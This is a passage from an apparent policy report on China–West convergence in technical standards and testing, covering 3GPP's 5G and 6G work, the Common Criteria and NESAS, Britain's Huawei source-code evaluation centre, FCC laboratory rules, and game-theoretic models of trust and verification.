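ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, examined the two main charges that American critics make against Chinese companies in 3GPP (ITIF 2021). The first is that the companies flood 3GPP with proposals. The second is that they vote as a bloc for the outcome their government prefers, because they expect punishment if they don't.

IEEE ComSoc reproduces a count by ABI Research in which Huawei had submitted 43,753 contributions to 5G standards, the most of any company. 3GPP had approved 15,266 of them, or 35%. But this count gives a minor correction the same weight as a new radio design, so it measures effort better than influence. EU Reporter's *Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia lead in 5G contributions* (2020) describes a study by the research firm Strategy Analytics in which Huawei led in total contributions, Ericsson in chairmanships and Nokia in the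 share of its papers that 3GPP approved. The patent figures are also a weak measure of influence, because companies declare their own patents essential and 3GPP does not check their claims.

The voting rules limit what a bloc can do. In 2018 a Chinese trade publication, quoted by the internet-industry commentary site CircleID (2018), put China's share of the votes at just over 23%. A bloc needs more than 29% of the votes cast to stop a proposal. Chinese companies could therefore stop one only if more than about a quarter of the other members abstained or stayed away, and could pass one alone only if nearly nine in ten did. Elections for chairs are easier to sway, because the last round is between two candidates and the one with more votes wins.

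The coding dispute is the best evidence of political pressure. Four Chinese companies changed sides within two months, and Lenovo, which had supported LDPC in October, backed polar codes for the control channel in November. In 2018 Chinese internet users attacked Lenovo as unpatriotic for its earlier position. Lenovo's founder phoned Huawei's founder to check that he was not offended, and Lenovo's leaders published a letter saying that Chinese companies should be united. After that, a Chinese company would think carefully before opposing Huawei in public. But Huawei had also wanted polar codes for user data, and it failed to get them despite support from the Chinese companies and several large European operators.

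ITIF concluded that 3GPP's governance was generally working well, that conflict was rare and that representation "does not appear dramatically skewed". It still advised American officials and companies to watch the process. That seems about right for 5G, although companies may face much of the pressure at home, where counting votes or proposals would not reveal it. In a doctoral thesis comparing how countries shaped 3G, 4G and 5G standards, Passalacqua suggests that a close partnership between government and industry is crucial when countries have similar technology and economic weight. China comes closer to that kind of partnership than the United States does.

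### Work on 6G

The next generation of standards, 6G, is still being developed jointly despite the sanctions. In December 2023, 3GPP's seven partners, including China's, announced that 3GPP would write the 6G specifications (ETSI's *3GPP Commits to Develop 6G Specifications* (2023)). More than fifty companies co-signed the proposal for the first study of 6G radio, according to 3GPP's *Generations of Mobile Standards*. China Mobile led the writing of the resulting report, which sets out requirements for 6G, including 20 key performance measures. 3GPP approved it in Singapore in June 2026. China Mobile says Chinese companies made more than 35% of the technical proposals, as reported in IT之家's *中国移动宣布牵头完成 3GPP“6G 场景和技术需求”标准研究项目* (2026).

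Apple and the Chinese company ZTE jointly moderated the discussion of error-correcting codes for 6G, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2025). The United States had cut ZTE off from its American suppliers for about three months in 2018. The study took LDPC and polar codes as its starting point, and 3GPP has since kept both in the same roles as in 5G. This suggests that polar codes have worked well enough, though replacing them would also have made it harder for operators to reuse 5G equipment.

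Under the timetable agreed in Singapore, 3GPP is to approve the work item for 6G radio in March 2027, freeze the main functions in late 2028 and complete Release 21, the first 6G release, in March 2029 (Qualcomm, *Building the 6G standard*, 2026). Participants at the meeting could not agree on how operators should move from 5G to 6G and postponed the question until September (IEEE ComSoc, *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21 which will specify 6G RAN, Core*, 2026). In late October, Montojo wrote in *Building the 6G standard* (2026) that the 5G foundation was in place and that attention was turning to specific enhancements, device requirements and deployment choices.

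## Testing a rival's equipment for security

A base station can comply fully with 3GPP's specifications and still contain hidden code that copies calls to somebody else's server. The only technical way to look for such code is to examine the equipment itself, and the tester has to allow for the possibility that the manufacturer is trying to defeat the test.

Testing network equipment for sabotage differs from testing a drug. Biology sets the rate of a drug's side effects, so a large enough trial will probably reveal them. Somebody who sabotages a router can put the fault where a tester is least likely to look, or write software that works properly only during a test. American regulators announced in 2015 that Volkswagen had done this with its diesel cars, whose engine software detected the conditions of an emissions test and limited pollution only then. A manufacturer can also pass a test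 honestly and change the product afterwards, because network equipment receives software updates throughout its life.

### How the Common Criteria work

The Common Criteria is the usual international standard for testing the security of IT products. The manufacturer first writes a security target, a document that states which parts of the product the test covers, which attacks those parts should resist and how. It can write this from scratch or follow a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. It then pays a laboratory to check the product against the target. The national certification body, usually a government cyber-security agency, licenses the laboratory, reviews its report and issues the certificate.

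The target also sets an assurance level from 1 to 7, which determines how closely the laboratory must look. In ISO's version, level 1 is "functionally tested", which means the laboratory mostly tries out the security functions. Level 2 is "structurally tested", which means it also studies a basic description of the design. From level 4 it examines some of the source code. A higher level means that the laboratory looked harder, not that the product is safer. A manufacturer can also reach a high level with a narrow target, for instance one that covers how administrators log in but not how the device handles traffic.

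### Why governments recognise mainly the simpler certificates

More than 30 countries recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates under an arrangement that dates from 2000. Some members issue certificates and others only accept them. Cyprus joined as an accepting member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A country that wants to issue certificates must first let experts from other members observe its certification body at work, much as the FAA observed China's certification of the ARJ21.

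The members originally recognised certificates up to level 4, but a revision in 2014 cut this back. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's cyber-security agency, BSI, recognition now covers products that strictly follow a profile the members have agreed together. For other products, it covers only levels up to 2 and the manufacturer's procedures for fixing flaws.

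The members wanted results that any licensed laboratory could reproduce. Two laboratories that run the same list of tests on a firewall should get the same results, but they may disagree when they examine its source code for weaknesses, because that work depends heavily on the examiner's skill. Governments therefore largely stopped accepting each other's decisions when these relied on judgement, though they still accepted those based on routine work.

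China does not belong to the arrangement. It has adopted the Common Criteria as a national standard, GB/T 18336, and its laboratories test products against that standard, so China and the members use the same method but do not recognise each other's results. Each side has some reason to distrust the other. The American certification body is part of the National Security Agency, which also breaks into foreign networks, and Western researchers have linked China's main evaluation centre to its Ministry of State Security.

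A Chinese company can still apply for a certificate in a member country. Spain, the Netherlands and others have certified a range of Huawei's network products. One Spanish certificate had a fairly narrow scope, covering the access-control software of a 4G base station. British engineers later read much more of the code for that type of product and found it to be of poor quality.

### The mobile industry's own tests

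The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, runs NESAS, a scheme specifically for network equipment. Auditors check how the manufacturer develops and updates its products. An accredited laboratory then runs test cases that 3GPP has written for each type of equipment. In one test, the tester scans the device for open ports, the numbered entry points through which it accepts connections, and compares them with the manufacturer's documented list. The device fails if it has an open port that isn't on the list. In another, the tester sends malformed messages to see whether the device crashes.

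Ericsson, Nokia, Huawei and ZTE have all taken part, so operators can compare them against a common baseline. But the tests are better at finding careless mistakes than deliberate sabotage. The test cases are public, so a manufacturer knows what the laboratory will try. The port scan would miss a hidden function that could be triggered only by a secret message on a documented port.

### Britain's Huawei centre

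Britain went much further. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Huawei owned the centre and, Verdict reports, paid for it. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, supervised the work and decided which products mattered to national security. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2019, and they needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

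These engineers could read Huawei's source code, and Huawei approved their building to store all of it. Huawei took a risk by showing an arm of a foreign intelligence agency the flaws in products it sold worldwide. The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. But if a flaw was nationally significant, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details so that Britain could protect its networks first. It did so in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020).

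Huawei owned and paid for the centre that examined its equipment, which invited suspicion, so the government set up the Oversight Board in 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government, Huawei, the centre and the telephone companies. GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. The accountants Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and reported no major concerns, but found that in 2019 the centre had released three reports to Huawei before formally sending them to the NCSC or the telephone companies. In 2020, Huawei was late in meeting six of the centre's nine requests for hardware. The audits did not cover the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed itself.

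### Matching the code to the equipment

The centre's hardest problem was to show that the source code its engineers read in Banbury matched the binary code that operators installed in British networks. People write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into binary code, the string of numbers that the machine runs.

Suppose the source code that checks a device's administrator password contains the line "if the password is wrong, refuse access". On an Intel-type processor, the compiler might turn that decision into two bytes, 75 0A, which mean "if the passwords do not match, jump to the refusal". If somebody replaces those bytes with 90 90, which mean "do nothing" twice, the device will accept any password. The source code is unchanged, so reading it more carefully would not reveal the problem.

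Engineers can check whether an installed program came from a given source by compiling the source again and comparing the result with the installed file. If two files of 10 million bytes match exactly, the program almost certainly came from that source. Compilers often add the date or a folder name, so the files might differ in 40 bytes, each of which an engineer can explain. But some compilers arrange the program differently each time. The files might then differ in a million places, and two altered bytes would be easy to miss.

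Engineers call a successful match binary equivalence. HCSEC first attempted one in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and finished sending it the following year. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones, so the centre had spent years examining incomplete programs.

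Access to the full source code was not enough to assure the equipment's security. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) records that Huawei and the centre could reliably rebuild only one of four pilot products. A year later, no British operator had been able to install even that one, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) traced the problems to the way Huawei built its software. Its build machines still held remnants of earlier work, many of its tools were long out of date, and some compilers gave different results from the same input. Carelessness could explain all of these faults, but they made tampering harder to rule out.

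| Year examined | Products evaluated | Builds the centre could match | Oversight Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | 1 of 4 pilot products, not yet installed | Only "limited assurance" that Britain had contained the risks |
| 2018 | 39 | No further products | Limited assurance, no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | 8 | Specific faults fixed, no overall improvement in quality |

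Even a perfect match does not prove that the equipment is secure. In 1984 Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a doctored compiler could insert a back door that appears in no source code. If the manufacturer supplies such a compiler along with the code, both files will contain the back door and still match. As the board pointed out, a match also does not show whether the code is any good.

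A match also covers only one version. In 2019 Britain's four operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each one. Huawei said they all came from a global product line, but the NCSC had no evidence of this, so the centre could not use any other country's analysis. Even close allies need to be confident that they have the same product before they can share test results.

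### What the centre found in the code

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018 and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better detection and some especially bad components, not to a decline in the quality of Huawei's work. Many of the flaws were basic, such as default passwords and weak encryption.

The centre compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the second of which was supposed to include the company's improvements. The first contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free software library for encryption, in four different versions. Whenever somebody discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei would have had to find and repair every affected copy. The second version had only six complete copies but still appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

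The engineers also counted how often the program copied data without checking that it would fit. An attacker can send too much data to such a program, overwriting neighbouring memory and possibly taking control of the device. Huawei's own rules required safe copying functions that check the size. On one circuit board that handled messages from outside, about 11% of the direct calls to the most common type of copying function were to unsafe versions. For functions that copy text, the figure was 22%. Some unsafe functions had been given names that began with "SAFE". The oversight board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

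Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better software engineering, but the NCSC never saw a plan it found credible. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's equipment for fixed-line networks, and Huawei's repair added a command that switched off other protections.

Huawei did better at correcting individual faults. Many of its circuit boards in Britain ran an old operating system that was about to lose its maker's regular support. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of these boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25%. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) calls this progress "remarkable" in a pandemic. It also states that Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported that year.

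### The decision to remove Huawei

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei supply part of the country's 5G networks. The decision was conditional on the centre's work, and operators had to keep Huawei's equipment out of the most sensitive parts and limit it to 35% of the rest. On 14 July the government reversed the decision. Operators could buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and had to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

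The stated reason was a change in American sanctions. In May 2020 the United States had barred foreign factories from using American technology to make Huawei's chips without a licence. Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts, and the NCSC doubted that it and the centre could still provide enough assurance about some of the new products. The centre had begun to examine redesigned products in late 2019, and early signs were that it would need to put much more effort into hardware.

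The sanctions also affected the examiners directly. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so it had trouble obtaining testing tools after the US government put the subsidiary on the Entity List. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list.

The Oversight Board no longer exists. The government says "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. CorpSignals' business-data page *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited* lists the company that holds the centre as still active in 2026. Huawei equipment remains in British networks.

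Other governments restricted Huawei without such a centre. Australia effectively banned it from 5G in August 2018 because it considered some suppliers likely to be subject to orders from a foreign government. In November 2022 the United States stopped authorising new Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment. Germany's BSI had created its own security certificate based on the GSMA scheme, but in 2024 the government still reached an agreement with operators to remove Huawei and ZTE parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026.

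### Whether deep testing worked

One view is that the British experiment failed. After ten years of unusual access to Huawei's code, Britain still could not say whether the company's equipment contained a back door. A missing check on the length of a message looks the same in the code whether a programmer forgot it or left it out on purpose for an intelligence service. Testers can also miss a planted flaw. If a product has 300 accidental flaws and engineers find 90% of them, 30 remain. A flaw planted by an expert is probably harder to find than the average accidental one, and an attacker may need only one flaw.

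The 2019 report did little to settle the argument about whether the defects were deliberate. The NCSC wrote that it did not believe they resulted from Chinese state interference. Huawei's chairman said the report confirmed there were no back doors (Huawei, 2019), which is a much stronger claim. A note by the law firm Skadden, *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), concluded that the report bolstered American officials' concerns.

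The NCSC disagreed and called the discoveries a sign of "the model working properly". Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* repeats the phrase. Both had an interest in defending the arrangement, but they had a good case. The centre found real flaws that any country's hackers could have used, and the operators learned which equipment to patch or replace. Whether the flaws were deliberate also matters less than it seems, because a spy has little need to plant a back door in a product that already has hundreds of accidental flaws.

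However, the centre did not show that Huawei's equipment was worse than its competitors'. Britain had no equivalent centre for Ericsson or Nokia. Asked why, the minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, said that Huawei carried heightened risks. That is a reason to examine Huawei first, but without a comparison an operator could not know how much safer it would be with another supplier.

The timing of the British decisions suggests that the government took testing seriously. It already knew about Huawei's poor engineering in January 2020, when it decided to let the company in with limits. It changed its mind after the sanctions threatened the centre's ability to examine new products. The official reason may also have been convenient, since the United States and many of the government's own members of parliament were pressing for a ban. It is hard to tell from the public record how much the concern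 about testing and the political pressure each mattered.

Testing could establish how well Huawei wrote its software at the time, but not what the Chinese government might order Huawei to put in an update ten years later. Australia's objection was about future orders of this kind, so even unlimited access to source code would not have answered it.

### American rules on Chinese laboratories

A government may also distrust the laboratory. Before a company can sell a phone, or many other kinds of radio device, in the United States, a laboratory recognised by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must test it. These tests mainly cover interference with other equipment and exposure to radiation. According to figures cited in the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), American laboratories tested 3.6% of the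 devices in 2024, and laboratories in countries that have mutual recognition agreements with the United States tested another 12.5%. Laboratories in other countries, including China, tested the remaining 84% or so.

In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising any laboratory that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. The term covers foreign adversary governments and companies on several American lists, and a stake of 10% counts as ownership. That September the agency began proceedings against seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled, and recognition of four more had already expired (FCC (2025)). By April 2026 it counted 23 laboratories that had lost or failed to obtain recognition, although its published list names one company twice. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Withdraws Four Product Test Lab Approvals Citing Control by ‘Foreign Adversary’* reports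 that one of the 23 was a joint venture with the German testing company TÜV Rheinland.

The FCC could exclude these laboratories without showing that any of them had falsified a result. Laboratories need accreditation to obtain recognition, but the agency notes that accreditation bodies do not consider national security. It was particularly worried about theft, because a laboratory handles new products before they go on sale and could pass the designs to a competitor. A rule based on ownership is easy to apply, but it excludes honest state-owned laboratories and misses dishonest private ones. In June 2026 the FCC began proceedings on a different ground, against a laboratory that had apparently submitted false results repeatedly and deliberately (FCC (2026)).

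On 30 April 2026 the FCC created a faster review for certain new technologies tested by laboratories in the United States or in countries with a reciprocal agreement. It also proposed to stop recognising laboratories in all other countries. China has no such agreement, so the proposal would exclude every laboratory there, including American-owned ones. The manufacturer of a phone assembled in Shenzhen would have to send it abroad for radio measurements that a local laboratory could make by the same method.

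## Which conditions produced convergence

China and Western states have converged much further in some fields than in others. The table shows how far they have converged at each of the four levels.

| Case | Test method | Test data | Assessors' judgement | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Yes | Case by case | No | No |
| Chinese COVID-19 vaccines | Yes | Through WHO | Through WHO | For travel only |
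| Nuclear power | Yes | One reactor design | No | No |
| Aircraft | Largely | Partly | Partly | Minor design changes and visiting aircraft |
| Mobile network standards | Yes | No | No | No |
| IT security certificates | Yes | No | No | No |
| Huawei equipment in Britain | No | Source code only | No | No |
| Radio tests for the American market | Yes | Yes, but shrinking | No | No |

The two sides share a method in seven of the eight cases. The exception is Britain's work on Huawei, where British engineers devised their own examination. The two sides accept each other's final decisions in only two cases, and in both a mistake would do limited harm.

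Rivalry can't fully explain why convergence is limited, since friendly governments rarely go much further. The OECD's *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* names the European Union and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand as exceptions, but finds that cooperation elsewhere has mostly followed "a path of least resistance".

### Two games

Political scientists often describe such problems with small games, in which each side makes one choice and its payoff depends on both choices. In a coordination game, both sides prefer any common standard to none but may disagree about which one to adopt. The 2016 dispute over 5G error-correcting codes was roughly a coordination game. The payoffs in the table below are invented, and Qualcomm's comes first in each cell.

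| | Huawei builds LDPC | Huawei builds polar codes |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm builds LDPC | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Qualcomm builds polar codes | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Once both companies have settled on a code, neither gains by abandoning it alone. Even the company that preferred the other code would drop from 2 points to 0, so the agreement needs hardly any enforcement. The companies' conflict comes earlier, over which code to choose. *Setting International Standards* (Mattli and Büthe, 2003) applies this game, known as the Battle of the Sexes, to product standards and distinguishes first movers from second movers. If Qualcomm has already committed to LDPC, Huawei's best reply is to follow.

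In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating no matter what the other does. If two governments agree to accept each other's drug data, either can cheat by quietly approving weak data from its own companies.

| | B is honest | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cheating earns A 5 points instead of 3 if B is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. The same is true for B, so in a single round both cheat and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been honest.

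Repeating the game can change this. Suppose each government values a payoff in the next round at 0.9 of the same payoff now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that this number can represent either impatience or the chance that the game continues, with almost the same mathematics. Suppose too that if B catches A cheating, both cheat in every later round.

- Honesty earns A 3 points a round, worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total.
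- Cheating once earns A 5 points now.
- If B detects it, A gets 1 point in every later round. That stream is worth 10 when it starts, or 9 today.
- If B misses it, A can go back to earning 3 points a round, which is worth 27 today.
- With a detection chance of *q*, cheating is worth 5 + 9*q* + 27(1 − *q*), or 32 − 18*q*.

Honesty is at least as good as cheating if 32 − 18*q* is no more than 30, so *q* must be at least 1/9, or about 11% a round. The threshold is the same for a government that plans to cheat every round until somebody notices.

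The threshold is low because A, if caught, would lose the benefits of many future rounds. If governments valued the next round at 0.8 of the current one, B would have to catch 25% of cheating, and at 0.5 it would have to catch all of it. A minister who expects to leave office next year may well value the next round at closer to 0.5. CNA (2023), an American defence research organisation, likewise lists policy-makers' time horizons and the consequences of being caught among the factors in nuclear cooperation between adversaries. Even above the threshold, honesty is possible but not assured, because if each government expects the other to cheat, cheating remains its best reply.

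In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) reports that earlier scholars classed arms limits and coffee quotas as prisoner's dilemmas, and product standards and air traffic rules as coordination games. On that basis, writing ICH guidelines, 3GPP specifications, IAEA standards, aircraft codes and the Common Criteria is mostly coordination. Accepting trial data, factory inspections, aircraft findings, network equipment or radio measurements is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because a manufacturer or its government can profit from a false result. The same is true of the vaccine listing, where WHO is responsible for detecting cheating. Reactor safety is a milder prisoner's dilemma, since a country that neglects it puts its neighbours at risk but usually suffers most of the harm itself.

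Fearon objects to sorting problems this way because governments nearly always have to bargain over terms and then enforce them, so most problems contain both games in sequence. The four levels fit his objection. Agreeing on a method is mainly coordination, and every level above it adds something a party can cheat on. Rivals can therefore make substantial progress on shared methods without moving to the higher levels.

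In his model, a long future makes cheating less attractive but also gives governments more reason to fight over the terms, so they may hold out for years. The EU–China aviation agreement suggests why the bargaining matters, because its terms are unequal and have no end date.

### What each side stands to gain

Market access is the most common reward for adopting somebody else's rules. China joined the ICH partly so that its drug companies could sell abroad, and COMAC is seeking European approval for the C919 partly because leasing companies want it. But the prospect of access can't be relied on to produce convergence, because it gives the importing government no reason to trust the exporter. Huawei opened its source code to British engineers for ten years, largely to stay in the British market, and still lost its place in the country's 5G networks.

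The cost of repeated testing also pushes regulators towards convergence, especially when companies bear it and can lobby to reduce it. Drug companies helped to found the ICH for this reason. In chemicals, the OECD estimates that sharing test data saves governments and industry €309.5 million a year. But the European Union and the United States were allies with a great deal of duplication to remove when they signed their broad mutual recognition agreement in 1998, and Golberg reports in *Giving Regulatory Cooperation a Reality Check* that it disappointed, although narrower deals on aviation and marine equipment did well. She adds that both sides are used to making rules and find it hard to recognise anyone else's.

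Harm that crosses borders can produce agreement quickly. Governments adopted two nuclear conventions within five months of Chernobyl. CNA recommends nuclear safety and security as areas for cooperation in which neither rival gains disproportionately. The United States and China opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing ten years ago, but NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, reports that strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement" on the subject. Experts from the two countries still met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

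Stolen nuclear material would endanger both the United States and China, so shared danger was not enough to produce convergence. Security work may be harder to share than safety work because it involves guards, alarms and their weak points. Commerce may also have helped with safety cooperation. Pan's history of American nuclear diplomacy with China describes the Haiyang power station, where China runs American-designed AP1000 reactors and was building its own version in 2024.

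Outside rules can also help officials who already want reform, as they helped China's drug and nuclear regulators. Aviation is a partial exception, because China reached a similar result with a different rule. Reformers may therefore want the result of an outside rule without wanting the rule itself. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, told Schmidt Sciences, a research funder, that Chinese aviation workers used to fear punishment for reporting mistakes. The American system protects people who report, but according to Ding's early interviews, China increased the punishment for staying silent and ended up with rigorous reporting. The FAA later held up China's aviation safety as a model for India.

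Entry conditions make a new member do some of the work before it gets a vote. The ICH asks applicants to implement three guidelines first, and the Common Criteria group sends observers to any country that wants to issue certificates. Such conditions offer some protection against what the political scientist Daniel Drezner calls "sham standards". Raustiala's reply to him, in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), describes these as rules so loose and ambiguous that they have no real effect. But 3GPP asks little more of a company than membership of a regional standards body, and its members use a common method more thoroughly than any other group in the table. In a coordination game like this one, members usually have enough reason to comply without strict entry conditions, because a company that ignored the specifications would make phones that did not connect.

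### Whether each side can check the other

Agreement is easier when the underlying measurements are reliable, as they were for the ICH's animal studies and the simpler Common Criteria tests. 3GPP is again a counterexample, because its members put polar codes into 5G despite conflicting test results. They could accept that risk because a slightly worse code would have reduced efficiency somewhat without letting anyone cheat.

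Poor measurement does far more damage in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the tests in the data-sharing example give a false alarm in 5% of the rounds in which both governments are honest. Cooperation will then eventually break down by accident. This makes it less valuable, so the chance of catching a real cheat has to rise from 11% to about 21% to deter cheating. British engineers had a version of this problem with Huawei, because they could not tell careless flaws from deliberate ones.

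Monitoring must also avoid exposing too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring under an arms agreement must be likely enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the monitored country becomes easier to attack, and that often no level of monitoring does both. According to them, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the government, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered only large warships, which governments could count by spying, without inspections.

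The data-sharing game can include the same trade-off. Suppose each government loses 1 point a round from secrets exposed by inspections, for as long as the arrangement lasts. Honest cooperation is then worth 2 points instead of 3, and the chance of detection needed to sustain it doubles to 22%. If the loss is 1.8 points a round, even certain detection is not enough to sustain cooperation.

Agreement is easier when tests reveal no secrets, but this is not a requirement. ICH and 3GPP methods are safe to share because they are meant to be published. Inspections are more sensitive, and China would not let the FDA into a trial site at a military hospital. But Huawei let an arm of British intelligence read its source code, which is about as much exposure as a technology company can accept. It must have thought the British market, or its reputation elsewhere, was worth the risk. *In Which Areas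 of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) considers the same concern in AI safety research, where joint work could share sensitive information or advance dangerous capabilities.

Results can be sensitive even when the tests are not. Ding found that industry groups such as the World Association of Nuclear Operators disclose very little to the public. The operator of a badly run power station will submit its figures if only other operators see them, but may refuse if newspapers will publish the ranking. He thinks private shaming has worked better than public shaming in these industries. However, this secrecy makes it hard for a foreign public or a rival government to check what the group has seen.

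Checking also has to be affordable, though the 11% threshold suggests that it need not be exhaustive. In 2019 the FDA made about 1,700 inspections, and its catalogue listed some 4,200 drug factories. If each inspection covered a different factory and caught cheating one time in three, a dishonest factory would have faced roughly a 13% chance of detection that year, which is above the threshold. The threshold rests on invented payoffs, so this only illustrates how occasional inspections can deter cheating.

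American use of Chinese trial data is harder to explain this way. The FDA inspected about three Chinese trials a year and still approved drugs on evidence from China. So few inspections can hardly have made the data trustworthy on their own, though the FDA had other checks, such as reanalysing the numbers and comparing Chinese patients with those in other countries. By contrast, the FDA and the European Union spent years assessing each other's drug inspectors, and reached an agreement despite the expense.

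Finally, technical work lasts longer if governments keep it apart from their security disputes. The ICH admitted Taiwan's regulator under a name that China's regulator could accept. The United States made exceptions to its sanctions so that American engineers could keep working on standards with Huawei. Kerry adds that people who had worked with Chinese participants in standards bodies often found them constructive. When China did try to game the process, the normal procedures screened out most of its weak proposals.

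Keeping politics out of a technical review protects the review but can achieve little else by itself, because ministers can still consider politics when they decide what to do with the result. British regulators approved the HPR1000 reactor design, for example, but the approval did not get CGN a reactor in Britain.

### Whose rules win

Several theories of international regulation disagree about who converges on whose terms. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), Drezner argues that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules. He defines great powers as governments that regulate very large markets, which at the time were the United States and the European Union. They agree when the benefits exceed the costs of changing rules that domestic groups have built their businesses around. When these costs are too high, the powers promote rival standards,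 and other countries split between those standards. Drezner's example is genetically modified food, on which neither the United States nor the European Union has got the other to change its rules.

The ICH fits this theory well, since three large markets wrote the rules and China joined later. The failure of the Swiss proposal to strengthen the nuclear safety convention also fits, since the United States opposed the proposal. China's campaign to get its C909 jet accepted one country at a time looks a little like the start of a rival system. 5G fits less well. The United States imposed sanctions on Huawei, but the company stayed in 3GPP, and the United States then changed its own rules to keep American companies involved. Drezner could reply that China had become a great power by then, so no agreement could have worked without it.

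Critics think Drezner gives too little weight to actors other than states. Florini, also in Cato Unbound (2007), writes that he "badly overstates his case" about the importance of states. Drug companies helped to write ICH guidelines and engineers settled the 5G codes, which supports her view. Adjustment costs are also hard to measure before the outcome is known. Drezner expects coordination to be least likely in mature or immobile sectors, including consumer products. Medicines are a mature consumer product, yet drug regulators have harmonised a great deal. He could say that adjustment costs were low for international drug companies, but a theory that assigns the costs afterwards can explain nearly anything. Fearon makes a similar complaint about the two games, because so much depends on which payoffs a scholar chooses.

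David Vogel's explanation, which he calls the California effect, relies less on agreement between governments. If a large market has strict rules, companies elsewhere may build everything to those rules to avoid making two versions, then ask their own governments to require the same of competitors. California is such a market, and its residents accounted for about one in eight dollars spent by American consumers in 2020. In an interview broadcast by the Arizona radio station KNAU (2022), Vogel gave the example of German carmakers in the 1970s, which asked Europe for stricter emission rules because they already had to meet California's.

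The statistical evidence is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* finds that developing countries which export cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards tend to have stricter standards themselves. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at what American states spent on reducing pollution between 1977 and 1994 and found "at best a minor role for California". This is weaker evidence against Vogel than it might seem, because the effect should be strongest for rules about the product itself. A carmaker cannot sell a dirty engine in California, but a Texan steel mill can sell its steel there however much the mill pollutes.

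The desire to sell in a large market helps explain why Chinese drug companies prepare ICH files and why COMAC wants a European certificate. It now also leads foreign companies to include Chinese patients in global trials, so that they can reach the Chinese market sooner. But this incentive mostly spreads the large market's requirements. A foreign company can meet all of them and still have to wait for the importing regulator to check.

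Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied what happens inside standards bodies by surveying more than 2,000 companies and conducting over 200 interviews. They summarise the results in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). They found that a country's companies do well if they hear about new proposals early and present a common position, and that the country's economic power does not determine its influence. European companies were organised this way for product standards and usually prevailed, while American companies were better organised for accounting standards and prevailed there.

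Chinese companies came closer to a single voice during the 5G coding dispute, when several switched to Huawei's side. This got their preferred code adopted for the control channel but not for user data. The theory had only modest success here because Büthe and Mattli studied bodies whose members are mainly national organisations, whereas 3GPP's members are companies. Huawei could therefore find allies in Europe, and Qualcomm in China.

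Krasner's study of global communications focuses more on power. It starts from the Pareto frontier, the set of deals in which one side can do better only if another does worse, so governments there are arguing over who gets more. In his cases, governments had little trouble when they only needed to coordinate, as when they allocated radio frequencies before the 1970s. When the choice of rule favoured some governments over others, relative bargaining power mostly decided the outcome, and new technology reopened old bargains by changing who was powerful.

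The history of Chinese mobile standards is consistent with the view that power shapes which standards are adopted. China's own 3G standard found few buyers abroad. By 2016 China had a huge market and a leading equipment maker, Huawei, and the global 5G standard adopted a code Huawei had backed for control channels, with a rival code for data. But this split also made engineering sense, so power may not explain the whole outcome.

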